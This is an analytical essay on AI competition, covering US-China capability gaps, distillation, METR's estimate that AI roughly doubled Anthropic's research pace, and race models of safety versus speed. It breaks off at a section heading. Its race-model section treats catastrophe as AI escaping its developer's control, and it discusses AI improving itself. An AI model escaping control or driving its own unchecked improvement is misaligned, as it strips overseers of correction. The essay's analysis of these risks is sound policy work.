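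The compute needed to train a model to a given level also falls quickly. By Epoch AI's estimates, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 in January 2026 after about 6 × 10^24 training operations. GPT-5 had scored 150 less than six months earlier with roughly eleven times as much compute, and Grok 4 had scored 147 with 86 times as much. The estimates for the two American models are speculative, and Grok 4 seems to have been unusually inefficient. Still, a follower clearly doesn't need as much compute as the leader used to reach the same level. The cost of running models at a given level falls too. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year earlier or less.

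A follower without enough chips can rent them, as Anthropic does. Chinese companies have rented chips abroad that they could not legally import.

Distillation may account for part of the low cost of Chinese models. Anthropic alleges that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax illicitly trained models on Claude's outputs. Transformer notes that a smaller company can in effect multiply its compute several times this way. If frontier compute grows four- or fivefold a year, a threefold multiplier is worth eight to ten months. That is more than the average gap between the US and China, so Chinese developers might be more than twice as far behind without distillation.

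This calculation probably exaggerates the effect, because distillation helps only with skills the teacher model displays, and the student's developer still has to work out how to use the material. Anthropic also competes with all three companies, and its charge depends on its own tracing of who was using its models. The timing of Chinese progress provides some independent evidence of distillation. Since autumn 2025, Chinese models have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index despite having less compute, and scaling01 thinks distillation could be one reason. He also lists other explanations: catching up is easier than leading, developers can train specifically for the skills this index tests, and he picked the two Chinese companies that had improved most.

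Kimi K3 is close to the frontier in programming but far behind in developing exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain this unevenness. American developers' safeguards block many requests for exploits, so distillation would provide few examples of exploits to train on. But Moonshot may instead have cared more about programming because that is what customers pay for.

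### What could slow them down

In *2028* (2026), an essay on where the United States and China might stand in that year, Anthropic argues that Chinese developers have stayed close through talent, gaps in the export controls and distillation. It thinks the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing the gaps and stopping the distillation. Anthropic would benefit commercially from both measures, but the estimate is reasonable. The essay cites a study in which tighter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. If compute grows four- or fivefold a year, an 11-fold advantage amounts to a lead of 18 to 21 months. If shared improvements in methods also triple what everyone gets from each chip each year, the lead shrinks to about 12 months.

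Even this would be a lead of one or two years, which China could still close. Anthropic expects research feedback to make the lead grow, but past leads cannot confirm this. Chinese developers have had far less compute than American ones for years without falling steadily further behind, although the loopholes Anthropic wants to close may be part of the reason.

A first test began on 19 November 2026, when an American rule started requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres, inside or outside China, that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it completely loses access to this computing power. If the interval rose from six months to twelve and each new model was still as far behind at release as before, Moonshot's average gap would grow by three months.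 The new models would probably also be further behind at release, because Moonshot would have trained them with less compute.

Withholding a model slows some followers more than others. Developers cannot distil a model they cannot use, and Chinese developers have taken longer than OpenAI to match Mythos. OpenAI matched it in about three months, although Anthropic had a public model of the same class, Fable 5, available for only the last of those months. Withholding a model is evidently weak protection against a rival with its own chips and experienced researchers.

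Chinese developers have started to restrict access too. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners. If the best Chinese models stop being available to download, smaller developers everywhere will lose their main source of nearly up-to-date technology. That would widen the gap between the few leading developers and everyone else, even if the gap between the United States and China stayed the same.

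### How the 2023 forecast has fared

Anthropic's pitch deck predicted that the makers of the best 2025/26 models would be too far ahead for "anyone" to catch up in later cycles. If "anyone" includes the main competitors, the forecast has been wrong so far. OpenAI had the best model for most of 2025, and Google and Anthropic both passed it within a year. Anthropic then took the lead with Mythos and lost it about three months later. The forecast would come true in this sense only if one developer kept its lead through several rounds of new models, and none has done so since GPT-4.

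The narrower reading, that only newcomers are shut out, has held up better. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were already the leading developers in early 2023, and they are the only companies to have held first place on the index since November 2025. But newcomers have come close. The company that is now SpaceXAI was founded in 2023, and its Grok 4 matched o3 in July 2025, a month before GPT-5 overtook both. DeepSeek and Moonshot, also founded in 2023, have stayed within about eight months of the leading models with far fewer chips. They are still behind, but the gap has not clearly grown, as "too far ahead for anyone to catch up" implies it would.

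It is too early for a final judgment on the narrow version, because the forecast concerns what happens after the best models of 2025/26, and the last of those came out only weeks ago. If a Chinese model reached Mythos's level by the middle of 2027, as scaling01's trend lines suggest, that would count against the forecast. The same trend lines show no Chinese developer overtaking the American frontier. A newcomer could therefore keep reaching the leaders' old level about a year late without ever seriously competing for first place.

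### Whether the record still applies

All these comparisons use models that outsiders could test, and developers' best models may be well ahead of those. In November 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer think the strongest models can be released safely.

Developers have delayed releasing finished models before. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before its release. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement and fifteen weeks before Fable 5 went on general sale. If the leader starts to hold its models back for longer than its followers do, the measured gaps will understate its lead. At 14 points a year, an extra six months of delay would hide seven points of progress, nearly as much as the measured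 gap between open and closed models.

OpenAI and Anthropic are particularly hard to compare because both are holding models back. The gap between their best models could be larger or smaller than the gap between their released ones, or the company that appears to be second could be ahead. A very large hidden lead should eventually show up as a big jump in a public release, but only if the company releases something close to its best model.

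The other reason for caution is that people did most of the research behind these leads. If AI takes over that research, a three-month lead could mean a much larger capability gap than it does now. The gap that three months represents has already grown on a small scale. Before reasoning models, three months of progress at the frontier added about 1.5 points on the index, and now it adds 3.5.

If research feedback were already widening one developer's lead, that developer's scores should keep rising faster than its rivals'. In the spring, Anthropic's seemed to be doing so. scaling01 calculated that, with Mythos included, Anthropic's scores were rising by 25 points a year, compared with 14 for OpenAI. At that pace Anthropic would have been above 170 by September, but its best public model scored 164. Unless Anthropic had a much better model that it hadn't released, the jump to Mythos did not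 start a runaway lead.

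## How much AI already speeds up AI research

Anthropic's public models have not pulled away from OpenAI's, but its internal progress seems to be speeding up. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. A permanent lead would most plausibly require AI to speed up AI research in this way. The pace would also have to keep rising, and rivals would have to get less of this help.

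### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published their findings as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI) quotes their list of what they saw, which includes test scores for unreleased models, internal surveys, headcounts, spending on AI agents, and figures on compute and the efficiency of training methods. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive.

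Most of the evidence METR could publish is test scores. METR tracked the scores of Anthropic's models over time on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. The data included three unreleased models, better than any the public had seen, that finished training between July and October 2026. Since October 2025 the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR also tried other statistical methods, changed the tests and left out some models, and almost every version gave a figure of about two.

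METR's overall estimate also draws on confidential evidence. It compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and it covers only well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3x or 3x. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of METR's summary, adds that the team disagreed internally, though most people on the project accepted the estimate.

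METR is confident that more computing power did not cause the acceleration in scores, because Anthropic's training compute had not started to grow faster. A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but METR doubts that any of them could have sustained it for a year. AI fits the timing better, since the scores began to climb faster at about the time Claude became able to program for hours on its own. METR's best guess is that AI causes about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

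The 80 per cent is AI's share of the increase in pace, not its share of the research. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, the pace would have risen by only 20 per cent without AI's extra help. That help therefore multiplies the pace by about 1.7 (2 ÷ 1.2). Anthropic's researchers were already using AI in the earlier period, so the multiplier would be somewhat larger if the comparison were with a company that had no AI at all.

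Outsiders cannot check how METR arrived at the 80 per cent because Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything that was not public, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions, saying that the details are commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster". If those details would help rivals speed up, Anthropic's lead depends partly on secrecy, and past secrets of this kind have not held rivals back for long.

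### Other readings of the test scores

The philosopher Toby Ord offers a less dramatic interpretation. Mythos came from a much bigger training run than earlier Claude models, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump. After adjusting for this, he estimates a speed-up of about 1.4 times. METR's finding about compute does not fully rule out this explanation, because a company whose total training compute grows steadily can still use an unusual amount on one model. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* made a similar point and suggested that progress might slow again once compute returned to its trend.

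The unreleased models are the best evidence against a one-off jump. If Mythos had been a single step up, its successors should have improved at the old rate from a higher starting point. thezvi argues that the public models fit this pattern but the unreleased ones do not. Including the unreleased models raises the estimate from about 1.7, which Anthropic had published with its model Haiku 5.5, to 1.9. But that change is small compared with the width of the confidence interval, and it is based on three models. Ord's version is still possible, and even in his version Anthropic has sped up.

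The baseline could also be too low. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, eleven months into METR's nineteen-month comparison period. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four industry-wide measures of capability, and attributed it to reasoning models. People invented reasoning models, so progress can speed up a lot without AI doing the research. Reasoning models probably don't fully explain Anthropic's acceleration, though, because its scores began to climb faster eight months after it released its first one.

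Anthropic may also tune its models to the tests in its own index, which would raise their scores there more than on Epoch AI's version. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, and scaling01 have both tried to convert Mythos's score to the public scale. The range scaling01 gave covers more than six months of progress at the recent rate, which is too wide to show whether Mythos was far above the trend.

All these tests also favour tasks that a computer can grade easily. Progress on messier work may have been slower, which would make METR's figure too high for AI research as a whole. But the index can also understate progress. METR notes that mathematics scores have not started rising much faster, although models have begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

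### What the developers report

Anthropic publishes its own measure of how much research Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company searched Slack messages and other work records and graded the work on a scale designed by Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises.

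By this definition, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90 per cent. None of the work had reached AL5, the level at which AI would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and build, test and deploy a solution by itself.

"Leads" overstates AI's role, because a person still chooses the task and checks the result. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's employees progress from carrying out tasks others have specified, to working out how to reach a goal, to deciding which problems are worth working on. AL4 covers the first two. Staff also told METR in interviews that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's conclusion that AI could not yet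 make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training entirely on its own.

Other figures measure activity. In May, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's code, and each engineer was producing about eight times as much code as before, though Anthropic warns that this overstates the gain in productivity. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any moment on the company's most-used internal platform.

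OpenAI has said it is making strong progress towards a model that can advance research on deep learning and alignment by March 2028. This is a target, so it is little evidence of how fast OpenAI's research is going now.

Anthropic's public statements about its overall speed have been cautious. Its policy commits it to stronger security and closer monitoring by the time AI doubles the pace of progress. In August its risk report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR calculated 1.97 from the private numbers and said that the public report understated the acceleration. Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it has passed the threshold. A company about to sell shares has a reason to boast about its pace, but it also has a reason to report a figure just below a threshold tied to costly commitments.

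### Why a share of the work is not a speed-up

Suppose that a research project takes 100 hours and AI makes 80 of them ten times faster. Those 80 hours shrink to 8, but the other 20 are unchanged, so the project takes 28 hours. The whole is 3.6 times faster, even though most of it is ten times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the overall speed-up is

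1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

| Share of the original work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if that share is 10 times faster | Overall speed-up if that share takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

The formula needs a share of the work as it was before AI arrived, so Anthropic's 26 per cent can't be used in it to conclude that Claude makes the company's research at most 1.4 times faster. In the example, AI speeds up 80 per cent of the original work, but that part takes only 8 of the remaining 28 hours. The same project, with the same speed-up of 3.6, could therefore yield a figure of 80 per cent or 29 per cent, depending on whether the hours were measured before or after AI arrived. Claude also helps with most of the work it doesn't lead, and the 26 per cent doesn't include the time that saves.

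Researchers also change what they do when some tasks become easier. One told METR that his colleagues now find promising directions by giving Claude ten ideas at once and seeing which work. Nobody would have tried most of those ideas by hand. Testing them increases Claude's share of the work and has some value, but less than if the researchers had thought all ten worth trying by hand.

Individual productivity also differs from the company's pace. In October, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR regards the answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought in informal Slack polls, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno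 a la IA* (2026).

People are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20 per cent faster, when it had made them 19 per cent slower. Models have improved a lot since then, but trials have become harder to run. When METR (2026) tried again, programmers avoided submitting tasks that they would hate to do without AI. AI probably helps most with those tasks, so the trial would have underestimated the speedup.

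A twelvefold gain for individuals and a twofold gain for the company could both be right. By Amdahl's law, a company becomes twice as fast if 55 per cent of its work gets 12 times faster and the rest stays the same. The gap could also arise because research depends on chips as well as labour. If labour makes up a third of the research effort, as Ho and Whitfill estimated, multiplying labour by 12 while the supply of chips stays the same multiplies the total effort by the cube root of 12, or about 2.3.

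Anthropic had earlier claimed that Mythos made its staff four times as productive. In response, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, proposed a stricter definition. A fourfold gain should mean that Anthropic would be equally happy if its staff lost AI altogether but did all their work, including meetings, four times as fast. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that Mythos was that useful.

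### What the forecasters disagree about

Some forecasts changed sharply after METR's report. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. He now says he was seriously wrong, and that the report makes him think superintelligence within one or two years is much more likely. His colleague Buck Shlegeris thinks there is about a one in three chance that AI companies will build superintelligence within the next year. In *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, research doesn't reach double speed until early 2027, so events are now a few months ahead of it.

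Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, extended Anthropic's automation figures forward and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The trend may not continue, because it consists mainly of a rise from below 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months, and the tasks that AI can't yet lead are presumably harder. But if Todd is right, research could speed up suddenly, as the table above shows. When AI does its share of the work ten times faster, raising that share from 50 to 80 per cent increases the overall speed-up from about 1.8 to 3.6. If AI became so fast that its share took almost no time, going from 90 to 99 per cent would raise the speed-up from 10 to 100.

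Much of the dispute is about how Anthropic's next models will score. If Mythos was a one-off jump, scores should soon return to roughly their old rate of improvement, but if AI research is driving the acceleration, they should keep rising at least twice as fast. A year at Ord's rate brings 1.4 years of progress at the old rate, and a year at METR's brings 1.9, so scores from several more models should be enough to tell the two rates apart.

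Even a lasting doubling of the pace would not be an intelligence explosion, which requires the pace to keep rising. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further and could not rule out much faster progress within six months. It found no bottleneck in ideas, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it is not confident in that finding, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. Whether AI starts making important discoveries without human direction would be more informative than another rise in the share of work it leads.

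Shlegeris points out that Ord's argument concerns the test scores, which were not METR's main reason for its conclusion. This is true, but only one side of the dispute can see any of the evidence METR mainly relied on, and that side can see only part of it. METR's record gives some reason to trust it. It has criticised Anthropic before, concluding that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its claim that automated research posed very little risk (METR, 2026). METR also did not expect to find a substantial acceleration.

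### Whether one developer is pulling away

If research feedback were making a lead permanent, one developer's rate of progress would rise while its rivals' rates did not.

Soon after Mythos appeared, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that an acceleration driven by Anthropic might be starting, but that it was too early to tell. Public scores since then do not show one. On Epoch AI's index, Anthropic's best public model scored 130 in June 2024, about 155 in February 2026 and 164 in September 2026, a gain of about 15 points a year in both periods. OpenAI improved at about the same rate, from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 166 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If Anthropic alone had doubled its pace in October 2025, it should have gained nearly four points on OpenAI every quarter and been well ahead by September 2026, but its best public model was two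 points behind.

Each of these rates is based on a few models, and Anthropic and OpenAI both have stronger models that they have not released. Karthik Tadepalli, the economist who estimated the returns to AI research, reached a different conclusion about Anthropic's pace. He used public data to test METR's result, expecting to cast doubt on it, but the test convinced him that the result was right. METR's report covers only Anthropic, so it cannot show whether OpenAI and Google have sped up by as much.

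METR found that Anthropic's acceleration looked smaller when measured against other companies' models than against Anthropic's own past progress. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its models were less tuned to the tests than its rivals' were. If Anthropic was catching up, some of its doubling came from closing a gap rather than from a self-reinforcing lead. No public data yet show one developer accelerating while the others stay at their old pace.

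## What race models say about speed and caution

Developers may race for a permanent lead even if nobody can get one. Economists and philosophers study this possibility by building race models. They specify what each developer expects to gain and lose, then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices that no developer would change given what the others are doing.

### How much caution a leader can afford

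*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that can gain speed by skimping on safety. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if any team's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds. The paper calls *e* "enmity", but it can stand for anything that makes a rival's win worse for a team than its own. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

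Suppose that the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the nearest follower by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − *D*. Its expected payoff from winning this way is about *s* − *D*, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if it lets the leader win. It therefore undercuts the leader if

*s* − *D* > (1 − *e*)*s*, or equivalently *s* > *D*/*e*.

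The leader can maintain safety of at most *D*/*e*, or total safety if *D* is at least *e*. Armstrong and his co-authors give the same result.

For example, if *D* is 0.3, the follower would have to give up 30 percentage points of safety to draw level. If *e* is 0.5, the leader can set its safety as high as 0.6 without giving the follower a reason to overtake it. The follower could win with safety just under 0.3, but it can expect the same payoff, 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, by letting the leader win. If *e* is 1, the leader can set its safety no higher than 0.3, and the probability of disaster rises from 40 to 70 per cent.

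Believing that a loss would be permanent raises *e*. A company that expects to come second and keep most of its business loses little when a rival wins, but one that expects to be shut out for good loses nearly everything. A large actual lead restores caution. With *e* at 1, doubling *D* from 0.3 to 0.6 raises the leader's safety back to 0.6. The most worrying case in the model is therefore one where developers expect a permanent winner but are still close together, as OpenAI and Anthropic are, at least judging by their public models.

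The *e* in this derivation is the follower's. Even a leader that wouldn't mind losing must cut its safety if the follower is desperate to win, because otherwise a less careful team wins. So a developer may have to hurry if its closest rival believes the first to arrive will win everything, even if the developer itself doubts this.

Sharing the prize would lower *e*. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses a version of this model to study developers' promises to share extreme profits. Suppose winning is worth 1 and losing to a safe rival is worth 0.2, so *e* is 0.8 and a leader with *D* = 0.3 can maintain safety of 0.375. If the winner has to give the loser 0.2, the payoffs become 0.8 and 0.4. The loser now gets half as much as the winner, so *e* falls to 0.5 and the leader can maintain safety of 0.6. A promise to give the money to charity wouldn't have the same effect unless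 the rival valued the charity.

### What teams know and how many there are

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowing more about capabilities can make a race more dangerous. The table applies their formulas to a case in which the teams' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In this case, the largest possible lead equals what another team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

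| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

The percentages are probabilities of disaster. Disaster is least likely when teams know no one's capability, including their own, because a team then can't tell that it is weak or in a close race, the situations where it gains by skimping on safety. At *e* = 0.5 in the table, it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. When capability varies much more between teams, it is safer for each to know only its own, because then only weak teams take risks, and they rarely win.

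Adding teams usually increases the danger. When everyone's capability is known, this is because the top two teams tend to be closer together. The gap between them averages a third of the capability range with two teams and a sixth with five. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. If capabilities range from 0 to 5 and *e* is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the probability of disaster from 3 to 1.3 per cent, because it is even less likely that all five are weak.

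This result doesn't show that AI companies should be more secretive, because teams in the model choose their safety level once and can't react to what they later see. If they could, information might let them check that a rival was also being careful. The model also leaves out money, so a team that is hopelessly behind has no reason to drop out.

### When followers give up

Models of patent races can allow a firm to drop out. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) considers two firms in a market that is profitable for one but not for both. One firm has started slightly earlier, and the firm with more research experience is more likely to make the discovery at any moment. If both continue, the early starter will be the first to reach the point where staying in is profitable even against a rival. The late starter foresees that it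 will then have to leave, so it leaves at once to save money, however small the other firm's head start.

This is an extreme version of what economists call the discouragement effect, and it depends on the follower being unable to overtake. Fudenberg and colleagues show that a follower may keep competing if it could finish a stage of research before the leader, or if the leader learns of the follower's progress only after a delay. In their in-between cases, firms compete hard when they are nearly level, and the follower drops out once the gap is large. Later models gave similar results. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), the leader tries harder than the follower, and both efforts rise as the gap narrows. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) found that both firms intensify their research if the follower catches up.

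The discouragement effect can reverse the usual prediction that a winner-take-all prize makes everyone hurry. A follower that knows it is behind and believes the lead is permanent should conclude that more spending is pointless. If it quits and the leader can see that it has quit, the leader has less reason to rush. The same belief can therefore speed developers up while they are level and make some of them quit once one is clearly ahead. In that case, the dangerous period is just before leads become permanent, because each developer wants to be in front when that happens.

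A follower may keep going, however, if it would lose more than the money it spent. Suppose a follower has a 10 per cent chance of winning $50 billion and must spend another $10 billion to stay in the race. Its expected winnings are $5 billion, so it should quit. But if a rival's victory would also destroy the follower's existing business, worth $60 billion, whether it quits or not, then winning is worth $110 billion more than losing. A 10 per cent chance of that is worth $11 billion, so it should stay. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) cites a 2014 model by Gelder in which a trailing player may greatly outperform the frontrunner if the loser faces a severe penalty.

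In *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices*, a follower is more likely to choose a riskier path to the innovation than a safer one that takes the same effort on average. "Riskier" here means that the firm's result is less certain, but a developer that is behind might also take risks with safety if an untested method were its only chance of overtaking the leader. In that case, some discouraged followers would drop out, and those that stayed in the race would be more reckless.

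*Racing with uncertainty*, an experiment based on Harris and Vickers's model, and *Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (2025) both found only mixed support for this theory in laboratory tests.

Discouragement probably has little effect on the leading AI developers. The company with the best public model has changed several times since late 2025, so overtaking is possible, and these companies' existing businesses would suffer if a rival won outright. Newcomers should be more discouraged, because they would have to spend billions before they had any prospect of leading. A government that sees a foreign lead as a threat to its security is the least likely to be discouraged, because quitting wouldn't protect it from the consequences of losing.

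### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate how much a race speeds up AI development. In the model, three developers start with AI that automates machine learning engineering and work toward AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each divides its compute among capability research, safety research and serving customers. Knowledge about safety builds up over time, so a slower developer is better prepared for each level of capability but spends longer exposed to that level's dangers.

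Gan starts from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. At full speed, with half of compute going to capability research and 5 per cent to safety, the transition takes 18 months and has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. If the three developers followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, the transition would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 5.8 per cent.

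Two forces separate these outcomes: competition for a commercial prize and shared risk. If there is no catastrophe, each developer keeps its own business, and one also wins a prize that makes up half of the industry's total value. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds of beating a rival to the prize by e^κ, where e is about 2.718 and κ measures how much the contest rewards speed. A catastrophe at any developer destroys all three businesses, but each developer counts only its own third of the damage when it decides how fast to go.

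Gan works out how much safer one more month of delay has to make the transition before a developer accepts it. With *N* developers, a monthly discount rate *r*, and a prize that makes up a share π of the industry's value, the thresholds are

- *r* under a common rule,
- *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π for a developer in a race.

Under the common rule, developers weigh the whole hazard only against the loss from waiting, and ignore the prize because somebody will win it at any speed. A racing developer counts only 1/*N* of the hazard, which multiplies its threshold by *N*, and also loses ground to its rivals when it waits. With *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25 per cent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, a month's delay is worthwhile under the common rule if it cuts the cumulative hazard by more than 0.25 percentage points, but a racing developer requires a cut of about 8.3 points. For small values, cumulative hazard is nearly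 the same as the chance of catastrophe. A racing developer therefore refuses a month's delay that cuts the hazard by 5 points, although the three together should accept it.

The next table shows the effect of removing either force. The 37-month figure comes from applying Gan's timing formula to a research share of 3.1 per cent.

| What drives the developers | Compute for capability research | Months | Chance of catastrophe |
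|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and shared hazard | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Contest only (each counts all the harm it causes) | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| Shared hazard only (speed doesn't affect the prize) | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 69 | 5.8% |

Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 per cent, which closes 91 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each developer already counts all the harm it causes, the chance is 33 per cent, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39 per cent of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65 per cent of the gap. The order matters because the effects of the contest and the uncounted harm multiply each other. When a developer counts only a third of the hazard, every private reason to hurry, including the prize, has triple the weight.

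These shares also depend on how dangerous full speed is. If full speed carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 75 per cent, the contest accounts for 69 per cent of the gap when it is removed first and 20 per cent when it is removed second, an average of 44 per cent. Shared hazard then accounts for slightly more of the gap than the contest does.

A research share of 0.06 per cent still leaves room for research, because compute in the model doubles every six months. After 69 months it has grown about 2,900-fold, so 0.06 per cent of it exceeds the developer's entire original stock. The rule's drawbacks also look small partly because developers in the model earn nothing from customers during the transition and don't count what patients or workers lose by waiting for better AI. A milder rule that allows at most 12 months of delay gives a 30-month transition with a 47 per cent chance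 of catastrophe, still far below 75 per cent.

### Restraint, publication and audits

A developer that slows down alone reduces the risk much less than the common rule would. If it cuts its research share to 0.06 per cent, its two rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. This reduction is 27 per cent of what the common rule would achieve. The developer would also finish about four years after its rivals, with only about a 1 per cent chance of winning the prize.

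Gan shows that rivals respond to a small amount of restraint by slowing down only if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the value of the business each developer keeps regardless of who wins, where *N* is the number of developers. If the prize is smaller than that, they speed up. The prize has to be more than three times as valuable with three developers, and more than eight times with four.

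Complete and immediate publication of capability research would work as well as the common rule. Nobody could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each developer's research would move all of them forward together, so each would weigh the full hazard against its own gain from arriving sooner. In practice, developers publish late and withhold some findings, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. The model also leaves out the harm that other people could do with published methods, because it treats the danger as AI escaping its developer's control. It therefore supports the claim that diffusion weakens the motive to race much more strongly than it supports releasing everything.

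Safety audits do not change the motive to race. Gan applies this point to the White House accord of September 2026, which includes audits but no limit on speed. If audits raised the share of compute that every developer spends on safety from 5 to 25 per cent, racing developers would also raise the share they spend on capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 53.6 per cent. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4.1 per cent.

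Audits might instead make each unit of safety research more productive. A 25 per cent improvement would lower the chance of catastrophe to 63 per cent if developers kept their old pace, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66 per cent. Audits still help in this model, because the extra speed cancels only about a quarter to a third of the gain. They might help more in reality if they also let outsiders check how fast each developer was going, which Gan doesn't model.

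### A contest fitted to the race it explains

Gan has no independent evidence of how strongly the AI market rewards speed (κ). He assumes that racing developers put half their compute into capability research, then sets κ at the value that makes this their best choice. The model therefore shows how strong a winner-take-all prize would have to be if developers were racing at that speed, knew the danger and had no other reason to hurry. It can't show that such a prize causes them to race at that speed.

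Even then, the contest is fairly mild. With κ at 0.075, a year's head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5, so a developer a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins the prize 55 per cent of the time. A belief that the first to arrive takes everything would correspond to a much higher κ. The outcome is very sensitive to κ, which nobody has measured. Doubling κ is enough to push the share going to capability research to its maximum of 95 per cent, with an 81 per cent chance of catastrophe. Halving κ cuts that share to 8 per cent and the chance of catastrophe to 49 per cent.

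The assumed danger matters just as much. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent, the κ that fits the same racing speed is only about 0.01, and a year's head start improves a developer's odds by a factor of about 1.1. If the chance is below about 12 per cent, impatience and shared hazard alone would make developers go faster than Gan assumes, even without a contest. Fast development is therefore weak evidence that developers believe in a permanent lead. They may think the danger is small, or want the revenue from better AI systems, which the race model leaves out.

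The 75 per cent is also a judgment taken from a scenario, and is far above the medians of 5 to 10 per cent that Gan cites from surveys of AI researchers. Those surveys didn't cover a full-speed transition, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but 75 per cent is clearly towards the pessimistic end. The 69 months and the 91 per cent depend on this figure, but the finding that racing is faster than the common rule does not.

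### When a slow pace can hold without a rule

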